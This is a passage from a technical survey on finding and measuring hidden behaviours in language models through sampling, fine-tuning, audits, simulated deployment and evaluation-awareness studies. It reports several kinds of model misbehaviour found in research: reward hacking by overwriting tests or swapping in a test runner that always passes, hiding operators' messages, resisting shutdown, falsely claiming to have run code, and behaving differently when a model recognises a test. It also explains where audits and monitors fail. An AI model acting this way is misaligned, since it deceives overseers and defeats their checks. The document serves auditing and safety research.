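BBG avoids the losses, but it clearly outperforms the original model only on AIME, where ten percentage points equal three of the 30 problems. These results are stronger evidence that ordinary training loses solutions than that reinforcement learning adds many new ones.

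Short training seems to add even less. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When the original model randomly sampled 64 answers per problem, it got at least one right for all 29 problems, and 23.5% of its individual samples were correct. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, but finds a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

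If a behaviour becomes common after a short training run that rewarded only the model's own attempts, it was probably already present at some rate. This inference gets weaker as the run gets longer. The lost AIME problems are also a reason to keep a copy of the original model, because training that brings out one latent behaviour can make others harder to find.

### How much information the training supplies

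Pass@k can show that a behaviour already existed only if the original model succeeds at least once. If it never does, the amount of training needed to produce the behaviour can still provide evidence. A model that already has a skill should need only a little training to start using it, whereas a model without the skill has to learn it from the examples.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information training supplies by the number of parameters it may change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap that the researchers targeted. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. That is far too little to contain a complicated skill, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the other parameters.

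Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information in the training examples instead. Before the model trains on an example, the researcher records its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. This is the number of bits needed to tell the model that answer. After training, the researcher measures the finished model's average loss on new examples. The *excess description length*, or EDL, is

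EDL = Σ (loss on each training example before training on it − average loss of the finished model on new examples)

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, so their loss is 2 bits per question. Both train on 1,000 questions and finish with a loss of 0.2 bits on new ones. The first model's loss drops to 0.2 bits after five questions, so its EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions, averaging 0.9 bits above its final value, so its EDL is 900 bits. Their scores match both before and after training, but the first model probably already had the skill.

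*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large part of an existing ability. Similarly, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill in the password-locked models.

Memorised answers do not count as learning under EDL. If the correct options are random, each answer takes 2 bits to encode during training, and each new answer still takes 2 bits with the finished model, so the EDL is about zero. It can be negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse on new examples.

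Donoway and colleagues show two properties of EDL that make it harder to use for latent behaviours. Learning the answer format produces its own early drop in loss, which a researcher could mistake for the recovery of a skill. Anything the model learns about rare inputs also contributes little, because EDL averages over all inputs. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000 would hardly affect it unless the researcher built the examples around that behaviour. EDL also needs a correct answer for every example, so it applies to supervised training but not directly to reinforcement learning.

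### Limited-parameter finetuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to propensity in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. All the models they test could produce the behaviour if asked, so they investigate which ones already tend towards it.

They train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. A judge scores the model's answers to other prompts during 100 training steps. The main result is the ratio

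R = final score with a fraction of the parameters / final score with all of them

A model with the hidden behaviour should reach a high R when the fraction of parameters trained is small enough that other models learn very little. The researcher has to try a range of fractions, because no model learns anything if too few parameters are trained, and every model learns the behaviour if too many are. The training is supervised and uses LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called an adapter. For the larger models, "5% of parameters" means 5% of the adapter's parameters.

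The researchers began with five model organisms based on Qwen3-8B. Each had one bad habit, such as omitting warnings about danger or agreeing with faulty reasoning, and showed it only if the system prompt said nobody would review the response. Ten other attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer, could not distinguish these models from controls that lacked the habit. After training 5% of their parameters, all five scored higher for their own habit than their controls did.

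An auditor may not have a matching control model, so Kane and colleagues also trained each of the five organisms on examples of all five habits. Four organisms learned their own habit almost as fully as they would have if all their parameters had been trained, but they did not learn the other four habits as fully. The fifth organism's habit was leaving tasks unfinished, which was hard for every model to learn.

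They then used models from AuditBench that other researchers had built. They set a threshold in advance and kept the seven of 13 models that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. The examples showed only a related behaviour. For the model that invents citations, they showed an assistant adding a false author to a real paper. All seven learned faster than Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10–20% of the adapter. This is encouraging for an auditor who can only guess roughly what to look for, but the threshold excluded models with weaker hidden behaviours, which would probably have been harder to detect.

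Two further experiments used behaviours that nobody had planted on purpose. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and WeirdChat's search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't. In about a million attempts, the same search found no prompt that made Qwen lash out at the user, and in about 920,000 it found none that made Qwen recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained each model on its known behaviour and two controls. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

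| Model | Behaviour in the examples | Score out of 100 before training | R at 5% of the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | At most 1 | 0.64 (0.50–0.78) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Lashing out in anger | At most 1 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Recommending hard drugs | At most 1 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Expressing distress | 15 | 0.89 (0.60–1.27) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answering in Greek | 0 | 0.00 |
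| Gemma 3 27B | Mentioning birds constantly | 0 | 0.00 |

The Qwen result is more impressive, because all three behaviours were almost absent from the ordinary test prompts before training. The control behaviours also started to appear with more parameters. Lashing out reached an R of 0.24 at 10% of the adapter, and recommending drugs reached 0.11 at 15%. A researcher who tried only a large fraction of the adapter might have concluded that all three were hidden in the model.

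But the three behaviours differ in more than whether the search found them. Safety training probably discourages anger and drug recommendations much more strongly than false claims about running code, and such claims can also fit into an otherwise normal answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples of false claims, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote those for the two controls, so a difference in style could have affected how fast Qwen learned. Dividing by the score with all parameters corrects for some of this. A stronger test would use exactly the same examples to train a similar model that doesn't make false claims about running code.

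The distress experiment included such a comparison. Gemma approached its full-training score with 15–25% of the adapter, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B did not. However, the R of 0.89 in the table partly reflects Gemma's score before training. That score was 15, and it rose to 35 with limited training and 39 with all the parameters trained. Without any training, R would have been 15/39, or 0.38. Limited training produced 20 of the 24 points gained in full training, or 83% of the increase, which is still far more than for Greek or birds.

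Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit and don't know how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't discover one that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't reveal which prompts trigger the behaviour. An auditor could use it to choose where to search, since a run on Gemma took only about an hour of GPU time, and then confirm the result with a prompt search.

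### Changes outside the target of training

Training on one behaviour can affect others. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's winnings in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent.

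The researchers then gave the model different tests, including one in which it divides money with someone who has no say in the split, and a questionnaire about narcissism. It was consistently more selfish than before training. A researcher who had tested only the trained model could have mistaken this selfishness for a trait of the original model.

Side effects are sometimes narrower than this. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on programming tasks that the models could cheat on. Both learned to *reward hack*, or earn the reward without doing the intended work, for example by overwriting tests or copying the expected answers. GPT-OSS also replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

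Both models cheated more than their untrained versions on several tests they had not trained on, including a chess task, but they often gave up after one attempt and cheated less outside programming. The researchers found essentially no change in wider misbehaviour. Scores on six tests for behaviour such as sabotage and helping malicious users stayed near zero, and they found nothing unusual in conversations with the models. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil reduced the cheating only briefly and didn't produce wider misbehaviour either.

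Both the trained and untrained Kimi sometimes failed a test for disrupting a monitoring system. Without the untrained model for comparison, the trained model's failures would look like a side effect of learning to cheat.

Some earlier studies taught models about possible cheats before training, but Yudelson and Ivanov did not. Both models still found their first cheats fairly easily, so the original versions must already have cheated often enough for training to reinforce it. Kimi cheated less often at the start, and training it was less successful. It is less certain that the dummy test program was an existing behaviour, because GPT-OSS found it only after training had rewarded simpler tricks.

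The researchers saw no wider misbehaviour, but other training runs might produce it. They suggest that their own training may have been too short or too narrow to do so, since nearly all the tasks involved software. They also report that supervised training can make both models broadly misaligned. A researcher who trains the model being tested therefore has to compare it with the original each time to check for side effects.

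### A procedure for attributing a behaviour

Before training starts, researchers should save a copy of the original model and sample many responses from it. They should give it the same prompts and tools as the trained model, and use a judge that doesn't penalise an answer for being in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any marked position raised the original model's scores on every benchmark. The number of samples should at least match the number of rollouts that training used before the behaviour became common, because otherwise the trained model has had more chances to show it.

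If sampling the original model doesn't produce the behaviour, the trained model can serve as the proposal model for the bound described earlier, because it now produces the behaviour often. Suppose the judge accepts all the trained model's responses, and their average log probability is −60 under the trained model and −69 under the original. The original's elicitation probability is then at least e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,100. Another 25,000 samples from the original would have about a 95% chance of containing the behaviour at least once. A much lower bound would be inconclusive, as with any proposal model.

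The researcher then trains three controls in the same way. The first is a similar model without the behaviour, as in a test for a hidden skill. The second is the tested model trained on other unusual behaviours, which shows how easily it learns in general. The third is the tested model trained with a reward unrelated to the behaviour, which shows how much changes from training alone. All the examples should come from the same source, and each run needs several repetitions because two runs can differ by chance.

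The next step is to plot the behaviour's rate against the amount of training, with the tested model and the controls on the same axes. A faster rise in the tested model suggests that it was already closer to showing the behaviour before training. The vertical axis should be logarithmic, because a linear scale hides an increase from one in a million to one in a thousand and so makes the later jump look sudden.

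Such a graph is easier to interpret for supervised training than for reinforcement learning. In a simplified model where the only choice is whether to show the behaviour, and p is the probability of showing it, demonstrations raise its log-odds at a rate of 1 − p and rewards at a rate of p(1 − p). Going from p = 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 8 units of training with demonstrations and about 1,000 with rewards. Starting from 0.0001, it takes about 10 with demonstrations and 10,000 with rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation shortens the delay, but reinforcement learning can still start slowly just because the behaviour was rare.

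Finally, the researcher takes the inputs on which the trained model shows the behaviour most clearly and runs the original model on each of them several hundred times. These inputs are often better tests than the ones used before training, because they are known to produce the behaviour in the trained model. The researcher can also give the original model the first few sentences of the trained model's response and let it continue. If it completes a cheat that it never starts by itself, it probably already had the skill, and training made it more likely to use it.

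Even a few successes from the original model, checked by hand, show that the behaviour existed before training, regardless of how the controls performed. If the original model never succeeded, but the tested model learned the behaviour much faster than every control, the behaviour was probably latent, though this evidence is indirect. But if the controls learned it just as fast, the training results give no reason to think that the original model had it.

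## What a measured rate or a failed search shows

A search for a latent behaviour either finds prompts that elicit it or finds none, and both results are easy to overstate. The rate measured on the prompts the search selected is usually too high and is a poor guide to ordinary use. A search that finds nothing may only have tried the wrong prompts.

### Selection and fresh samples

Suppose a search covers 10,000 prompts that each elicit the behaviour in exactly 1% of responses. If the researcher samples 20 responses to each prompt, about ten prompts will show the behaviour three or more times by chance, a measured rate of at least 15%. Reporting those prompts with their original counts would overstate the true rate at least fifteenfold.

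The remedy is to measure the rate on new responses, excluding those that led to a prompt's selection. In 200 new responses to each of the ten prompts, the behaviour would appear about twice per prompt, which matches the true rate of 1%.

Prompts that work also need new samples. If ten of the 10,000 have a true rate of 20%, about eight of them will reach three hits in their first 20 responses, so the researcher will have about 18 candidates, including about ten that were only lucky. In 200 new responses, a prompt that works will get about 40 hits and a lucky one about two, which is enough to separate them easily. The eight working prompts will have averaged about 23% in their first samples, slightly above their true rate, because the two with fewer than three hits were excluded.

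Fresh samples don't correct the judge's errors. If the judge mistakes advice about ice for encouragement of self-harm, it will do so again on the new responses. Selecting a model or checkpoint by its score creates the same problem as selecting a prompt that way. Someone who reports the worst of 16 models, or the highest point in a training run, has picked a number that is partly due to luck and should measure that model or checkpoint again.

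### The rate on one prompt and the rate in use

Even an accurate rate for a found prompt belongs only to that prompt. How often the behaviour occurs in use also depends on how often people send such prompts:

rate in use = Σ f(x) × p(x)

where f(x) is the share of all inputs that are x, and p(x) is the elicitation probability. One kind of prompt might work 90% of the time but occur in only one conversation in ten million. Another might work 1% of the time but occur in one conversation in a thousand. In a billion conversations, the first would produce about 90 cases and the second about 10,000.

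Almost nobody will send the exact text of a prompt found by search, so the researcher has to describe the kind of situation it represents, estimate how common that situation is in a sample of real conversations, and test new prompts of the same kind. Without these steps, the finding is open to a criticism described in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The criticism is that the behaviour's frequency in real use remains unclear, because researchers found it by deliberately searching for it.

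Bloom, the Anthropic tool described earlier, averages over many scenarios, but a language model invents them. Gupta and colleagues used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and a bias towards choosing themselves. For each model and behaviour, they generated three sets of scenarios, with 100 rollouts per set. In each rollout, an agent plays the user and any tools, and keeps trying to elicit the behaviour until it succeeds or runs out of turns. The elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7 out of 10, therefore measures how often a persistent agent succeeds.

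The result also depends on which agent tries to elicit the behaviour. In one test, a model had secret instructions to grow steadily more enthusiastic during the conversation. With GPT-5 as the agent, this model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary version on the ten-point scale, while other agents produced a difference of about six points. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the full configuration with every Bloom result.

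The tool is much better at comparing models under one configuration. It gave clearly higher rates for nine of ten models with secret instructions than for their ordinary versions. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, but its ordinary version promoted itself about as much. The best judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86, though on only 40 transcripts.

### Measuring what changes the rate

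Researchers can also measure how the rate changes with the circumstances. Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI took this approach mainly because such changes help to distinguish between explanations. If a model resists being shut down, for example, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may have pushed it to resist. Varying whether the model is under threat helps to tell these apart. The behaviour they wanted to study was also rare. Their first scenarios typically produced no cases, so they had to revise them until some appeared. The resulting rates depend heavily on those revisions, but comparing two versions of a scenario can still be informative.

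They built 11 environments in which a model could act against its operators' wishes. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide a message recommending that the company stop using the AI. The researchers then varied 12 factors independently and at random. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing a goal, such as a conflict between its aims and those of the humans. The other six included the date and instructions to avoid misbehaviour. In total, they collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted

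P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b is the starting level for a given model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the shift due to the setting of factor i. The shifts act on the odds, p/(1 − p). A four-percentage-point rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2, but one from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.17. The fitting is Bayesian, starting from a prior that assumes little about the effects and using the data to narrow the range of plausible values for each one.

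These comparisons can go wrong through *circular analysis*, in which researchers draw conclusions from the same feature they used to find the behaviour. Suppose a researcher writes 50 versions of a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, and runs each 50 times. If the true rate is 2% for every version, the version with the most cases will most likely show four, or 8%. The researcher then removes the threat from that version, runs it another 50 times and sees one case, or 2%. The threat had no effect, but it appears to have quadrupled the rate.

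Sampling both versions again would expose this error, but not a subtler one. After many revisions, the wording may elicit the behaviour only in combination with the threat, so that almost any change to the scenario would lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing each revision on randomly chosen models and settings of the factors. They kept revisions that raised the average rate, so the process did not favour scenarios with a threat over those without. They also registered their research questions in advance.

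To divide the explained behaviour between the two groups of factors, they measured how much better the equation fitted the data with the strategic factors alone (Gₛ), with the others alone (Gₙ) and with all 12 (G). The strategic share is then

[Gₛ + (G − Gₙ)] / 2G

which averages what the strategic factors add on their own and what they add to the others. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%. Giving the model a goal, or a conflict with its operators, changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5, UK AISI reports. Where these two factors had a clear effect, it was an increase in 92% of cases. Whether the action would actually achieve its aim made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that the models were carefully weighing consequences.

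Measuring a factor's effect on behaviour does not show why the factor has that effect. Goal conflict had a very strong effect on recent Claude models in a scenario where the user asks for an urgent email about buying processors. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. Asking counted as unsanctioned behaviour, but it may have been ordinary caution. The researchers also don't know how far any of the effects would hold in more natural settings, because they had tuned every environment to produce the behaviour.

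### Rates from real conversations

A developer can look for misbehaviour in its own traffic. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. OpenAI used a language model to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused this. The failures described are less dramatic than sabotage or blackmail. In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it can't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data.

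Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. They are therefore a good place to look for violations, but this ratio doesn't give the overall rate, which Sheahan does not report. Searching only these conversations can also miss most violations. If the user's mood worsened in 5% of conversations and violations were twice as common there as elsewhere, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations. The search could miss flattery, for example, which might well improve the user's mood.

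In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. Graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. After the release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real traffic to check the predictions. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models.

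The predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where OpenAI had a test set of difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. OpenAI had chosen those prompts because they had caused misbehaviour before, so this is direct evidence that selected prompts can be a poor guide to how models behave in actual use.

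However, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates had hardly changed. It also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

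Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, which is still small enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one. But WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, so it might be less useful for predicting the behaviour of other companies' models.

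### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether complete transcripts were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In tests for scheming and reward hacking, the model's own reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of rollouts, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. In the simulated deployments, both measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real figures, which strongly supports starting tests from real conversations.

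Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. If a model shows a behaviour in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and it recognises 80% of the test set, the measured rate will be 0.2%. But the evidence for such changes is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In other research it cites, the direction of the effect varied between models, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to measured rates. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because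 the model mentioned being tested so often.

A model that does not mention a test may still have recognised it. In UK AISI results cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being prompted, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Someone who tracked only unprompted mentions would conclude that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

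*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of recognition in open models and found that their results were barely correlated, so researchers have to name the measure they used. A baseline from ordinary use also helps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions tests in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The two rates were similar outside the jailbreak tests, in which a user tries to get round the model's restrictions. According to the report, a lack of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

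Donnelly and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity could reveal information missing from its text. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of interpretability methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations. The symbol mostly tracked exam-style questions. When the system prompt didn't mention testing, it appeared in 99.7% of answers to one multiple-choice benchmark but only 5.0% of responses to a set of harmful requests. The researchers consider this an easy case, so the failure is discouraging for harder ones.

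Better simulation can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so close to the original that the models tested could barely tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models identified the test much more easily when the task offered an opportunity for sabotage, because the situation was unusual. The researchers argue that this would not bias the result if the same task would make the models equally suspicious in real use.

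Järviniemi and colleagues found that a goal conflict with the operators made both unsanctioned behaviour and remarks about testing more likely in the Claude 4.5 models. Part of the measured effect on behaviour could therefore come from the model treating the scenario as a test or as fiction.

### When a search finds nothing

Souly and colleagues also found no confirmed sabotage when they had four models from 2025 act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage work on AI safety. A judge flagged a few rollouts, but a manual review of some of them found only false alarms. The researchers call the result initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage in Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a model might sabotage work only when it was confident it would not be caught, or after some trigger that the scenarios lacked.

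If the rollouts are independent, finding no hits in n rollouts puts a behaviour's rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a behaviour with rate p needs about 3/p rollouts for a 95% chance of appearing. For 3,000 rollouts, the limit is about 0.1%. For 100, the number Gupta and colleagues used, it is about 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.003%, roughly the smallest that Williams and colleagues aimed to detect for new kinds of misbehaviour, takes about 100,000 rollouts.

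The limit applies only to the kind of input sampled. Three thousand rollouts could be one response to each of 3,000 random prompts, or 100 responses to each of 30. In the second case, the 0.1% limit covers only those 30 prompts. If about 9.5% of similar prompts brought out the behaviour every time, a sample of 30 would still have a 5% chance of missing them all.

Missed cases and refusals weaken the result further. If the judge catches only 60% of real cases, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. Refusals matter when the question is what a model does after accepting a task, because a model that refuses the work cannot secretly sabotage it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the safety research in the UK AISI scenarios. If 40% of 3,000 rollouts end in a refusal, only 1,800 test the behaviour, and the limit for those also rises to about 0.17%.

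The same calculation applies when a researcher samples risky inputs more heavily and corrects for it afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest doing this because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Say that 1% of traffic resembles the prompts a search has found, and the researcher tests 5,000 conversations from that 1% and 5,000 from the rest. If the behaviour appears 50 times in the first set, those conversations add 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. If it never appears in the second, the rest of the traffic could still add up to 0.06 points, six times as much. To lower that limit, the researcher has to test more ordinary conversations, however well they understand the risky ones.

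An adaptive search gives no such limit. An investigator model chooses each prompt based on earlier results, so the prompts are not a random sample, and a million failures do not show that the rate in use is below three in a million. A failed adaptive search can still be better evidence than random sampling, because its prompts are chosen to elicit the behaviour. How much better depends on whether the search would have found the behaviour if it existed.

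Jang and colleagues (April 2026) found that models trained to withhold a behaviour can resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit it, so a flat reward curve doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent.

### Testing the search on planted behaviours

To test whether a search would have succeeded, a researcher can run it on a model organism with a similar planted behaviour, as a *positive control*. The model organism can also supply confirmed examples of the behaviour for tuning the judge. Souly and colleagues found their judge hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage.

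*AuditBench* provides 56 of these models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with each of 14 behaviours planted in four ways. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. To make the models harder to examine, *AuditBench* then trained them not to confess, using either examples of good denials alone or a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

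An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows the average success rate for some of the tools. In the "assisted" versions, another language model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results to the agent.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
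|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted completion of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted sampling of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted writing of the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and the same three techniques without assistance | 34.5–35.0% each |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering of the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

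Without assistance, the agent often failed to use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Some tools made the agent worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these.

The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. In ordinary chat, the agent rarely noticed this, and tools that read or alter activations didn't help. When the agent could have the model write the user's messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

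The planting method made at least as much difference as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and from examples of denials, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had KTO training. With assisted text completion, the best tool overall, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

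How much a failed search should count depends on which of these detection rates applies. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and uses a search that never gives false alarms. If the search finds such behaviours 86.6% of the time, a failed search should lower the estimate to about 12%. If it finds them 22.2% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. Nobody knows which group of planted behaviours better resembles those that arise in ordinary training, so a control that uses only one group could give false confidence.

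AuditBench probably makes the task easier than a real audit. The agent knows that a behaviour has been planted and has ten guesses. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, so finding them is weak evidence that a search would find rare ones. AuditBench adds that behaviours planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than those that emerge more gradually. A behaviour planted as a control for a rare one should be about equally rare, and the person running the search should not know what it is.

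A researcher with access to the weights can also use limited-parameter finetuning to look for a behaviour that no prompt has brought out, but this method's error rates in realistic audits are unknown.

### What to report

| Item | After a positive finding | After a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Search budget | Number of prompts and rollouts tried, including discarded ones | The same, with the number of refusals, time-outs and crashes |
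| Inputs covered | Where the prompts came from, and how common such inputs are in use | The source, language, length and format of the inputs, and whether the search was adaptive |
| Judge error | Share of flagged responses that people confirmed | Share of known cases that the judge caught |
| Resampled rates | Hits and total for new responses to each selected prompt | Upper limit from a separate random sample, if there is one |
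| Controls | Rate in a comparison model, or with the suspected cause removed | Planted behaviours that the same search found and missed |
| Access used | Text, probabilities, activations, fine-tuning or weights | The same, with how often the search actually used each tool |

Either report should also state how the researcher measured test recognition and what result the same measure gives on real conversations. If an auditing agent can go back and retry a conversation, as in the UK AISI study, the report also has to specify which attempts count. Souly and colleagues calculated separate results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts. An agent that goes back whenever the model mentions a test will produce final attempts with few such remarks, even if the model made many in earlier attempts.

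For a failed search, a short statement can contain most of this. Here is an invented example: "We sampled one response to each of 3,000 random first messages from WildChat and found no cases. The judge caught 45 of 50 known cases. A separate adaptive search of 200,000 prompts also found nothing. When we planted ten behaviours in copies of the model, the same search found only six. We used only text access." A reader can work out from this that the rate on such messages is probably below about 0.11%, that the adaptive search could easily have missed something, and that neither result covers long conversations.
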